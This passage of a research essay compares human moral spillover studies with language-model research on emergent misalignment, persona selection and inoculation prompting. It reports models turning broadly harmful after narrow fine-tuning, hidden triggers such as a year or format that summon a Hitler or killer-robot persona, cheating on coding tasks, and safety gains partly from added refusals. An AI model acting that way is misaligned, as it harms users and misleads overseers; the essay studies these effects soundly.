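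None of the theories predicted the results well. The credits theory predicts that after a good deed, people will hold back from a wrong in the same area for fear of hypocrisy. Ferguson and colleagues instead found a licensing effect of 0.25 in those cases, and none in the cases where the theory predicts licensing. This test treated every bad act as blatant, including the ambiguous hiring decisions in Monin and Miller's scenarios. When the researchers reclassified the acts by how easily people could justify them, only five effects remained in the group where the theory predicts restraint, and neither group showed licensing. The credentials theory did no better under either classification. Self-perception theory failed too, because people were no more consistent when the first act was real or when both acts were of the same kind, once the researchers controlled for other differences between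 experiments. It also made no difference whether the first task directed people's attention to their behaviour or to their identity, the distinction behind much of Mullen and Monin's list.

### Repeated dishonesty

Most of these experiments involve a single first act, often one that people only remember or imagine. Bad conduct may have a different effect when people repeat it. Neil Garrett and colleagues tested this in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016). Participants saw a clear picture of a jar of coins and advised a partner, who had a poorer picture, on how much money it held. Their exaggeration grew over successive rounds when it paid them at the partner's expense, but not when it benefited only the partner.

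Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. Over time, the amygdala responded less to their own dishonesty, and a larger drop was associated with a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision. Garrett and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, meaning that lying feels less bad with repetition and so people restrain themselves less. The link is a correlation, and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt. Participants might also have become bolder because nothing bad had happened to them.

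Like fine-tuning, and unlike the two-step experiments, this kind of escalation involves repeating similar acts many times. But the participants told the same sort of lie throughout, so the experiment shows only that dishonesty can grow within one task. It doesn't show whether these people would then have stolen something or treated a stranger unkindly, which would be the human equivalent of value spread.

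### Blame that reaches a group

Psychologists also use "moral spillover" for a change in the observer rather than in the person who acts, as when someone sees one individual do wrong and then thinks worse of others in the same group. Eric Uhlmann and colleagues found that people held a criminal's biological relatives partly responsible for the crime. This is value spread in the observer, much as players in FeldmanHall and colleagues' trust game distrusted strangers who resembled a cheat.

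Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people extend blame from one AI system to others. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software that disrupted everyone's work, to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the software was ordinary. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind in general were to do various immoral things. The misdeed raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

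In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. An AI's misdeed raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while a human's left the rating of all humans almost unchanged, at 4.15 compared with 4.05. Thirteen earlier experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues had similarly found that people generalized more from one algorithm's mistake in running a welfare programme than from one person's.

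Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard, in which people judge AIs more harshly. Participants' ratings of AIs did change more than their ratings of humans, but even after reading about the malicious AI, they thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. The larger change may also be reasonable, because people know far less about AIs than about humans. They have met many humans and know how much humans vary, so one more bad one should hardly alter their opinion.

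The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. This would fit a generalization gradient, since blame spread from one assistant to other assistants but not from one person to humans in general. However, they did not measure how alike participants thought the members of each group were. Unlike the first experiment, the second also named the assistant, used a wider group and asked everyone about both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have stopped the blame from spreading to humans.

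## Whether good and bad conduct carries over in networks

Researchers can run a version of the two-step experiment on a language model in two ways. They can train the model on good or bad conduct, which changes its weights and can affect every later conversation. They can also put good or bad conduct in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. Only training produces value spread in the strict sense, which requires a change in the learner.

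Emergent misalignment shows that training a network on bad conduct in one area can worsen its conduct in others. Training on good conduct is the more informative test, because moral licensing would make the network's other conduct worse, while moral consistency would make it better.

### Training on good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues, the OpenAI team that looked for a common factor in 13 models, also published a training experiment in June 2026. They had a language model write realistic conversations in which good behaviour takes judgment, such as helping someone stop a medication safely or planning a risky firmware update. The conversations covered 12 subjects and 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

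The researchers then trained a model by reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with the new conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. A baseline model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

The new model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built tests of honesty, safety, health advice and other conduct, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three declines were statistically significant. With this kind of correction, about 5% of significant results are usually false alarms, which would be one or two of these 33, so at least some of the declines are probably real. But declines were rare, and moral licensing would have made them the usual result.

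To test how far the improvement could spread, the researchers trained another model with new conversations about health only. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains were significant, as was one decline. On impossible coding tasks, which give a model an incentive to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversely, a model trained on the new conversations, excluding those about health or science, still gave better health advice.

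The coding result is the closest match to the human experiments in which licensing seems to occur, where people do a good deed and then get a tempting chance to do wrong. People behaved slightly worse on average, while the model behaved better, though how much better is uncertain. On a different measure of misconduct in such coding tasks, the model trained on all 12 subjects scored 47.3%, barely below the baseline's 49.7%.

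With the original reward, the model improved on seven of ten representative tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it did not improve significantly on any of them, so the conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of requests in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. In cases where both models answered, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, though the advantage was sometimes tiny. On a test of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, it scored 0.551 against 0.549. On a test of deception in the model's written reasoning, it scored slightly lower, at 0.610 against 0.613. More frequent refusals may explain much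 of the apparent gain on those two tests.

A model might also behave better only because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real users, and the trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, smaller than on the other tests. Recognition may explain part of that difference, or the baseline may have had less room to improve on realistic material.

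Training also made the model's good conduct harder to undo with instructions. The researchers instructed both models to give poor medical guidance and tested them on health and mental health questions. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful guidance raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not become less responsive to instructions in general.

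Finally, they fine-tuned the trained model on bad medical advice. Its scores on two health tests fell by an average of 0.26, compared with about 0.33 for another model given the same advice. On three broader alignment tests, its scores fell by about 0.10 and the other model's fell by 0.36. The trained model learned most of the bad advice, but the harm spread much less. However, the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the protection could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding good conduct.

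### Narrow safety training under four constitutions

A much smaller amount of good conduct can have a large effect on a model that starts out badly behaved. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to be helpful without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 dangerous requests.

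The researchers wrote four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles. One is based on judging actions by their consequences, another on duties that hold whatever the consequences, a third on virtuous character, and the last on subordinating the assistant to human goals. A larger model criticized the answers to harmful requests using one constitution and rewrote them. The researchers then trained Mistral on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

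The 500 harmful requests were of many kinds in the broad version of the training, all about harassment in one narrow version, and all about illegal activity in the other. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the 240 test requests after each version.

| Constitution | Many kinds of request | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
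| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequences | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the worst of the narrow models gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as the original. To check that the narrow training sets did not include the kinds of requests used in the tests, Del Pinal and colleagues removed every request about weapons from the harassment set and every request about misinformation from the illegal activity set. Training on the filtered harassment set still cut harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons from 97.6% to between 32% and 44%. Training on the filtered illegal activity set cut harmful answers about misinformation from 90.7% to between 13% and 29%.

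The harassment models gave harmful answers to 1–17% of requests about harassment itself, so the improvement was smaller for weapons than for the trained subject. We would expect this from a generalization gradient, although the researchers did not measure how far apart these subjects are in the network.

The test counts a refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The helpful half of the training data should discourage this, but the models may mostly have learned to refuse. Since refusal tends to generalize across harmful requests, these results are weaker evidence than OpenAI's that good conduct spreads to other kinds of conduct.

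A second test shows that the models learned more than refusal. The researchers asked them whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Narrow training under the duty constitution raised agreement with duty-based statements by 33 points when the data covered harassment and 31 when it covered illegal activity. The constitution about consequences raised agreement with utilitarian statements, which are based on the good an act produces, by 23 and 14 points respectively. The subordination constitution raised agreement with deferring to authority by only 12 and 7 points. The virtue constitution could raise agreement only slightly, because the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements.

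Good training therefore did more than make the models better in one general way. Vocabulary may explain part of this result, since statements about duties could be more familiar to a model that has learned to explain refusals in terms of duties. All the models also came from the same original model with 7 billion weights, and a model that already refuses most harmful requests would have much less room to improve.

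### A good or bad past in the prompt

The human experiments usually involve one act, so a prompt can match them more closely than training, which involves many examples. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, built a test called MoralLedger in which the model plays a named actor, such as Alex, and reads a line about something good, neutral or bad that Alex did last week. The acts come from a collection that people had already rated. Alex then faces an unrelated decision. In one, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all of it, half of it or nothing.

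The decision stays the same while the history changes, so a difference in the choice must come from the history. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each option instead of sampling answers, and rotated the option labels in case the model favoured a particular letter. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion weights.

A good history raised the average probability of the good choice in all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant in five. The rise ranged from 0.3 percentage points in the smallest model to 9.7 in Gemma 2 9B. A bad history had no significant effect in any model. The gap between the two histories was largest in Gemma 2 9B, at 15.4 points. The bad history lowered the probability by about 5.6 of those points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 13.8 points to a rise of 1.5.

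In Ministral 8B, a bad history raised the probability of the good choice by 0.9 points, which La Cava and Tagarelli describe as similar to compensation. The interval runs from -0.1 to 2.0, which includes zero, so the effect may not exist. A good history also raised the probability, by 1.8 points. Perhaps any mention of moral conduct nudges this model towards the good option, in which case the effect of a bad history would not be compensation.

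The researchers also gave the models three histories at once. With more good histories, the models generally became more likely to make the good choice, while adding bad ones usually made little difference. Only Llama 3.2 3B moved steadily towards worse choices as bad histories accumulated, while Ministral and Qwen 2.5 7B showed signs of compensation.

It is unclear how much of this depends on the actor's own conduct. When someone other than the actor did the good act, its effect was significantly smaller in four models, but it still shifted choices in three. Pleasant events with no moral content also shifted choices in three models, and good acts had a significantly larger effect than they did in only two. So part of the effect may come from pleasant text making a pleasant choice more likely.

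The models' choices can move in the bad direction, even though a bad history hardly moves them. As in the search for a misalignment direction, La Cava and Tagarelli subtracted a model's average activity after neutral histories from its average after good ones, which gave them a direction d. They then gave the model a neutral history and changed its activity h to

h' = h + s × d,

where s sets the strength and can be positive or negative. At a moderate strength, adding d raised the probability of the good choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. They had chosen where in each network to intervene partly by looking for places that worked in both directions, but they measured these effects on separate examples. The weak response to bad histories therefore doesn't mean that the models had no worse choice within reach.

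### Bad examples in the prompt

Showing a model bad answers can affect its behavior more than telling it about a bad act. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt containing 16 questions answered with harmful medical, financial or extreme sports advice, then asked an unrelated question. They tested 11 models on up to 48 open-ended questions, leaving out any on the same subject as the examples.

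Rates of misaligned answers ranged from zero in two Qwen models to 21.4% in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the examples, almost no answers were misaligned. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest rate in the study, 24.2%, but after examples that were false and harmless, such as the claim that a person's true name can be used to curse them. The usual summary, a range of 1% to 24%, leaves out the unaffected models.

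Longer prompts generally had more effect, although two false answers in the prompt were enough to make Gemini 3 Pro give some misaligned answers. Larger models were usually at least as susceptible as smaller ones. Afonin and colleagues tested four models with 64 examples of insecure code in the prompt and found no effect in any of them. Betley and colleagues had found no effect in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples. Training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment, so prompting doesn't simply reproduce the effects of training on a smaller scale.

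The reasoning that some models write before answering suggests that they are instead continuing the pattern of the examples. About two thirds of the reasoning texts behind misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that safety warnings would break the pattern, and then told an untrained diver that nothing bad would happen. The prompt presented the examples and the final question in the same format, which looks very much like a request to continue in the same way.

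Afonin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a short instruction. "Prioritize safety" cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate after false examples from 24.2% to 1.2%, while an instruction to prioritize the context raised it to 41.2%. The safety instruction also lowered the rates of the other three models. The context instruction raised the rates of two of them and left Grok 4's about the same. If the examples had changed what the model valued, a short instruction would be unlikely to reverse most of the change. The results fit better with a model that still recognizes the harm but treats the examples as instructions.

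### Essays about Putin

A third kind of prompt experiment tests whether a model's own writing changes the opinions it expresses afterwards. It is based on research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous and, instead of stopping, is likely to question the evidence or remember a grandmother who is 90 and smokes heavily. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view and often move towards the view they have defended. This shift is larger when they believe they chose freely to write the essay, or occurs only then.

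Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position, by 2.2 standard deviations after a favourable essay and 1.8 after a critical one.

It is misleading to compare these effects with the much smaller ones found in people. The standard deviation in a human experiment reflects differences between people, whereas here it reflects only the variation between one model's answers. That variation is probably much smaller, so the same change in opinion would produce a larger effect size.

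In a second experiment, with 900 conversations, some prompts told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. Other prompts ordered one kind. Ratings after favourable and critical essays differed by 4.2 standard deviations when GPT-4o was told it could choose, and by 3.2 when it was not. Lehr and colleagues accept that favourable text in a prompt could make later text more favourable, which would explain much of the shift. They argue that this would not explain why choice matters, and that the effect of choice resembles a human sense of self. Differences in the essays' quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the effect either.

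*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary on the experiment, disputes this. It reports that an essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o wrote it. Irrelevant details of a prompt can also have extreme effects on a model's answers, and this doesn't require anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data against the critics' evidence.

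The critics explain the basic shift better, because dissonance depends on a person's own act. Their result doesn't fully explain the effect of choice, but the two prompts differed in wording, and a model can respond to the wording of an offer without any sense of having accepted it. GPT-4o also shifted its ratings a great deal when it had no choice, which people usually don't do. The experiment therefore supports consistency within a conversation but gives little reason to think the cause is the same as in people.

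### Comparing the directions

The results for networks and people agree more for good conduct than for bad.

| First step | People in two-step experiments | Networks after training | Networks with conduct in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | More help after a small favour, possibly some licensing | Better conduct on most other tests | More good choices in most small models |
| Bad conduct | No reliable rise in bad acts, possibly some compensation | Worse conduct on unrelated questions | Little change after a described act, worse answers in many models after 16 examples |

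Training a network on good or bad conduct in one area produces the same kind of conduct in others, while human experiments have reliably found this carryover only for good conduct. A developer relying on those experiments would have rightly expected training on good conduct to help, but would have had little reason to expect emergent misalignment.

MoralLedger comes closer to the human results, since good histories mostly made good choices more common and bad histories had little effect. Its procedure is also closer to that of the human experiments, because the model is shown one act and then makes one decision. But a model playing Alex may be predicting what someone like Alex would do, so the similarity could come from that prediction rather than from any effect of the model's own past.

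### Whether the comparison is fair

Most of the human experiments involve a single first act, while the insecure-code models learned from 6,000 examples. A small effect per act could go unnoticed after one act but become large after thousands. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of doing an unrelated wrong, and each bad act adds 0.002 to the log-odds. One act raises the chance to about 1.002%, which no experiment could detect. If the effects simply add up, 2,000 acts raise it to about 36%. The lack of negative consistency after one act is therefore weak evidence about the effect of thousands.

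The figures in this example are invented, and effects need not add up. In most of the MoralLedger models, three bad histories had hardly more effect than one. People might also compensate for a first bad act out of guilt, but feel less guilt each time they repeat it. The effect would then change direction with repetition, and a two-step experiment would capture only the start of the sequence.

The human experiments also usually measure the second act within minutes, although the foot-in-the-door effect lasted two weeks in Freedman and Fraser's study. A person who declines to donate just after recalling a good deed may give as usual the next day. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes a network's weights, and the change stays until further training alters it.

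Networks also differ from people in having no reputation to maintain during training. The analysis by Rotella and colleagues found licensing mainly when someone was watching. A network in training has no one whose good opinion it could rely on later or lose by giving a bad answer. If licensing is mostly a way of relying on a good reputation, the human evidence would lead us to expect its absence in networks. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, but recognizing a test doesn't give them a good reputation to rely on.

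Training also doesn't reward a network for balancing one act against another. A guilty person may feel better after helping someone, but a network that learns to write insecure code gets no lower loss for being kind elsewhere. In the earlier formula for a single training step, compensation would require a negative K between two kinds of bad conduct, so that making one more likely made the other less likely. Licensing would require a negative K between two kinds of good conduct. The formula allows either, and the few significant declines in OpenAI's study might be examples.

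Habit is a closer human analogue of the training process. A habit forms when someone repeats an act many times in similar circumstances, often for a reward, until those circumstances alone can prompt it. This fits the finding that remedies for emergent misalignment can leave bad conduct that appears only when a question resembles the training data. But a habit is usually a specific response. Someone who habitually skips safety checks at work does not necessarily become cruel at home, so habit gives little reason to expect emergent misalignment to be as broad as it is.

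Escalation, as in the growing lies that Garrett and colleagues observed, is the better of the two human analogues for training on bad conduct because it matches that training in direction as well as in repetition and reward. Their experiment tested only one kind of lie, however.

A fair human test would have people practise one kind of conduct repeatedly, then measure a different kind. Researchers could randomly assign people to several weeks of paid work that rewards either careful, honest advice or ordinary sales talk. A month later, in an apparently unrelated study, participants would have a private opportunity to cheat for money. This would be close to OpenAI's health experiment and would avoid the ethical problem of training people to do harm. If those who had practised honest advice cheated less, good conduct would carry over in the same direction in people and networks. If they cheated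 more, licensing would have occurred despite repetition, delay and the absence of an audience, and the difference from networks would be much harder to attribute to the design of the human experiments.

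## Inferring character from an act, in people and in networks

In the two-step experiments, people who had done one bad thing were not reliably more likely to do another, but observers expect them to be. Someone who learns that a colleague has padded an expense claim may stop trusting that colleague with confidential files, even though the claim had nothing to do with files. The observer has inferred the colleague's character from one act and used it to predict others. If training leads a network to make a similar inference about the assistant whose replies it produces, broad misconduct after narrow training is much less surprising.

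### How people read character from conduct

Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argued in 2015 that moral judgment is largely person-centred. People want to know whom they can trust, so they treat an act partly as evidence about whoever did it. They can therefore judge one act less wrong than another but think it reflects worse on the person's character. In a 2011 experiment by David Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, participants thought it less immoral for a man to beat his girlfriend's cat than to beat his girlfriend, but they thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character. Clayton Critcher and colleagues found in 2013 that people think worse of someone who pockets the money from a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitates first.

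Circumstances can weaken the inference. In the early 1970s, Harold Kelley used the term discounting for people's tendency to give less weight to one possible cause of an act when they can see another. An order, a threat or a good excuse is another possible cause, so an act done under orders should reveal less about the person. People discount, but not fully. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 to 70. When the students believed that the writer had chosen the side, their estimates averaged about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the critical one. When they knew that the writer had no choice, the averages were 44 and 23. An assigned essay is little evidence of its writer's attitude, yet the gap fell by only about half.

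Daryl Bem's self-perception theory applies the same reasoning to one's own conduct. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than a control group did, while those who got $20 hardly differed from the control group. Bem's explanation was that $20 is reason enough to lie, so the students who got it could learn nothing about their own opinion from having lied. Festinger preferred an explanation based on dissonance, and self-perception theory did poorly in Ferguson and colleagues' analysis of moral conduct. The evidence that people infer character from other people's acts is much better than the evidence that they act on such inferences about themselves.

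Bayes's rule puts the inference into numbers:

odds of bad character after the act = odds before × P(act | bad character)/P(act | good character).

Suppose one colleague in 100 is dishonest, and that dishonest colleagues pad a given claim half the time and honest ones 2% of the time. Dishonest colleagues are then 25 times as likely to pad a claim, so seeing a colleague do it raises the odds that they are dishonest from 1:99 to 25:99, and the chance from 1% to 20%. If the manager had told everyone to pad their claims, and 90% of both groups obeyed, a padded claim would leave the chance at 1%. An observer would have no reason to expect anything different from this colleague in other matters, and in general, the weaker an act is as evidence of character, the less it should change what observers expect elsewhere.

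### Characters in a language model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from or describes particular people, such as narrators, villains and users of web forums, and predicting their words requires some model of what each of them is like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, call these simulated characters personas. On their account, later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Training the Assistant to give a particular answer to a request makes it more like the sort of character who would answer that way, so a developer who wants to predict how the effects will spread should ask what that character is like.

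In the simplest version, fine-tuning works like Bayes's rule:

weight of a character after training ∝ weight before × P(training answers | character).

Suppose a model starts with three possible characters for the Assistant. A careful expert leaves an undisclosed vulnerability in 1% of programs, a careless beginner in 30% and a saboteur in 90%. The table shows how examples of insecure code would change the probability of each character.

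| Character | Before training | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 98.9% | 71.7% | almost 0% |
| Careless beginner | 1.0% | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 6.5% | 96.0% |

If the saboteur also gives a harmful answer to half of all ordinary questions, and the others never do, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 3.3% after one example and 48% after five. If the user instead asks for vulnerable code to show to a class, and all three characters comply 90% of the time, the weights on the characters don't change, so the rate of harmful answers doesn't either.

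These numbers are too extreme to take literally. After 6,000 examples the saboteur would be a certainty, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. A small change in the assumptions would also defeat the excuse. If the saboteur complied with the teacher's request 91% of the time instead of 90%, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds in the saboteur's favour by more than 10^28. Each fine-tuning example evidently does not carry the full weight of new evidence, and Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian view is somewhat too strong. The rule is much more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

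If this account is right, networks resemble human observers because they learned from text that people wrote. The account might also explain why networks differ from the people in the two-step experiments. Text reflects how writers think people behave, and a character in a novel who sabotages a client is probably more likely than a real person to do other bad things afterward. A network that learned from such characters would show more negative consistency than people do.

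### Old birds and a bad Terminator

The account should also apply to traits that have nothing to do with good and bad. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and put the number of US states at 38. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it behave as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes led it to give partisan answers about Israeli politics.

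The old bird names are linked to the number of states because someone who uses them probably lived when there were fewer states. A general good-or-bad factor cannot explain these results, and similarity between prompts doesn't help much, since a question about birds is not especially similar to one about the number of states.

Two further experiments involve harmful conduct. In the first, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each is harmless and none identifies him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. In the second, they trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, a film robot, has in the second and later films of the series. The model adopted malevolent goals when a prompt set the year to 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the Terminator is a killer.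 The training contained neither the date nor the malevolence, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the character. Carry-over from the trained behaviour alone would have produced weaker benevolence in 1984, not malevolence.

As with insecure code, the bird examples fit two characters equally well: one who always lives in the 19th century and one who lives there only when asked about birds. Under Bayes's rule, two characters that make the same predictions about the data keep the same relative weight however many examples there are, so which one is favored depends on their relative weight before training. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining contains many 19th-century speakers and none who change century when the subject turns to birds. The general persona would then be easier for fine-tuning to reach, much as general misalignment was the more efficient solution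 for models trained on bad medical advice. They describe this as an explanation after the fact and offer no general theory for predicting how behavior learned from a new dataset will spread.

Changing the pretraining text tests the idea more directly. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to some models' pretraining data and descriptions of good behaviour to others'. After the usual later training, the models given descriptions of bad behaviour behaved worse, and those given descriptions of good behaviour behaved better. Statements can also change a model's behaviour without demonstrations. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had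 never trained it on German answers.

### A villain's voice inside GPT-4o

If fine-tuning selects a character that existed beforehand, researchers might be able to find it inside the model. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that one feature became notably more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a fan fiction villain.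 The researchers named it the "misaligned persona" feature.

Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from fine-tuned models removed almost all misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but only some after training on bad legal information. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, though at strengths that caused misalignment the answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off. The feature seems to work for both code and advice, which fits poorly with the different misalignment directions that Li and colleagues found for those two kinds of data. The models and methods differ too much to say which result is more typical.

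OpenAI also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for giving wrong information or writing vulnerable code. In its written reasoning, the original model sometimes mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained one occasionally described itself as having a "bad boy persona". In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and brought its misalignment to zero by fine-tuning it on only 120 examples of secure code. This quick recovery is what we would expect if the helpful Assistant persona had become less likely but was still available.

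### When the answer has an excuse

Several experiments have tested the prediction about excused acts. In one control, Betley and colleagues gave users a reason for requesting the insecure code, such as teaching, but kept the assistant's answers exactly the same. Training on this data caused almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, so the code itself cannot be the whole cause.

Inoculation prompting uses this control as a remedy. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that excuses the behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, not to bully as praise for real bullying would. Anthropic has used the method to train its commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the misalignment that resulted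 when models learned to cheat in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the 90 Hitler answers, which shared an unusual format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on this mixture without inoculation gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, four of the ten never gave Hitler's name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. Misaligned answers to general questions in the unusual format fell less, from 11% to 6%.

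The suppressed behaviour can come back when the test includes the inoculation instruction. With it, the models identified as Hitler almost every time, more often than models trained without the remedy, and misaligned answers rose to 13%. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found the same pattern after training on five sets of bad advice with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction of this kind and 48.1% of the time with it. Some of the 48.1% may be obedience, because the instruction was to be malicious.

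Obedience can't explain why harmless instructions also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same malicious-assistant sentence, and the model gave misaligned answers when told to be a direct, honest assistant or a truth-seeking AI. The original GPT-4.1 and a model trained on secure code did not. In the Hitler experiment, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the persona. By contrast, an observer who has excused an actor for playing a villain would not withdraw the excuse on hearing that the actor must never play one.

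Similarity in the network's internal activity predicts these triggers better than similarity in meaning does. Kwon and colleagues tried many instructions and measured how similar the internal activity under each was to the average activity for the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-weight model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. The result is correlational, but it suggests that inoculation works partly like discrimination training, by tying the behaviour to a context.

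A second experiment by Kwon and colleagues tested capitalization rather than misconduct, so explaining its results doesn't require a theory of character. They trained models on answers written in a foreign language and entirely in capital letters, with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses". The models were meant to learn the language without the capitals. Again, internal similarity predicted which instructions would bring the capitals back, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of wording had a weak negative correlation.

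The formula for a single training step gives a simpler explanation. If an instruction already makes the model likely to give the training answer, the error is small and training changes little. Dubiński and colleagues tested something close to this with false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on false answers it had written itself under that instruction, and 21.6% after training on false answers written by another model. In two open models, misalignment under the instruction was also higher when the training answers were less probable for the model. But the persona account predicts much the same, because under Bayes's rule, data that were already expected change nothing. Evidence from excuses therefore can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

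### Prompted villains and fine-tuned ones

Li and colleagues dispute the view that emergent misalignment is a model adopting a general evil persona. If it were, a fine-tuned model should behave like a model told to play a villain. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models instructed to be evil, and with the same models given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. They used all 2,000 of their prompts rather than the smaller set, because an evil instruction had helped to select that set. The table shows the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code data and the harm in the answer.

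| Source of the misconduct | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo | Gemma | Average | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | -0.856 | -0.644 | -0.645 | -0.836 | -0.745 | 27.7 |
| Evil instruction | -0.079 | -0.280 | -0.663 | 0.693 | -0.082 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.228 | -0.005 | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.429 | 17.5 |

Harm fell with distance in every fine-tuned model. With an instruction to be evil, harm showed no trend on average, and with evil examples it tended to rise with distance. This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning works through the same mechanism as an instruction to be evil.

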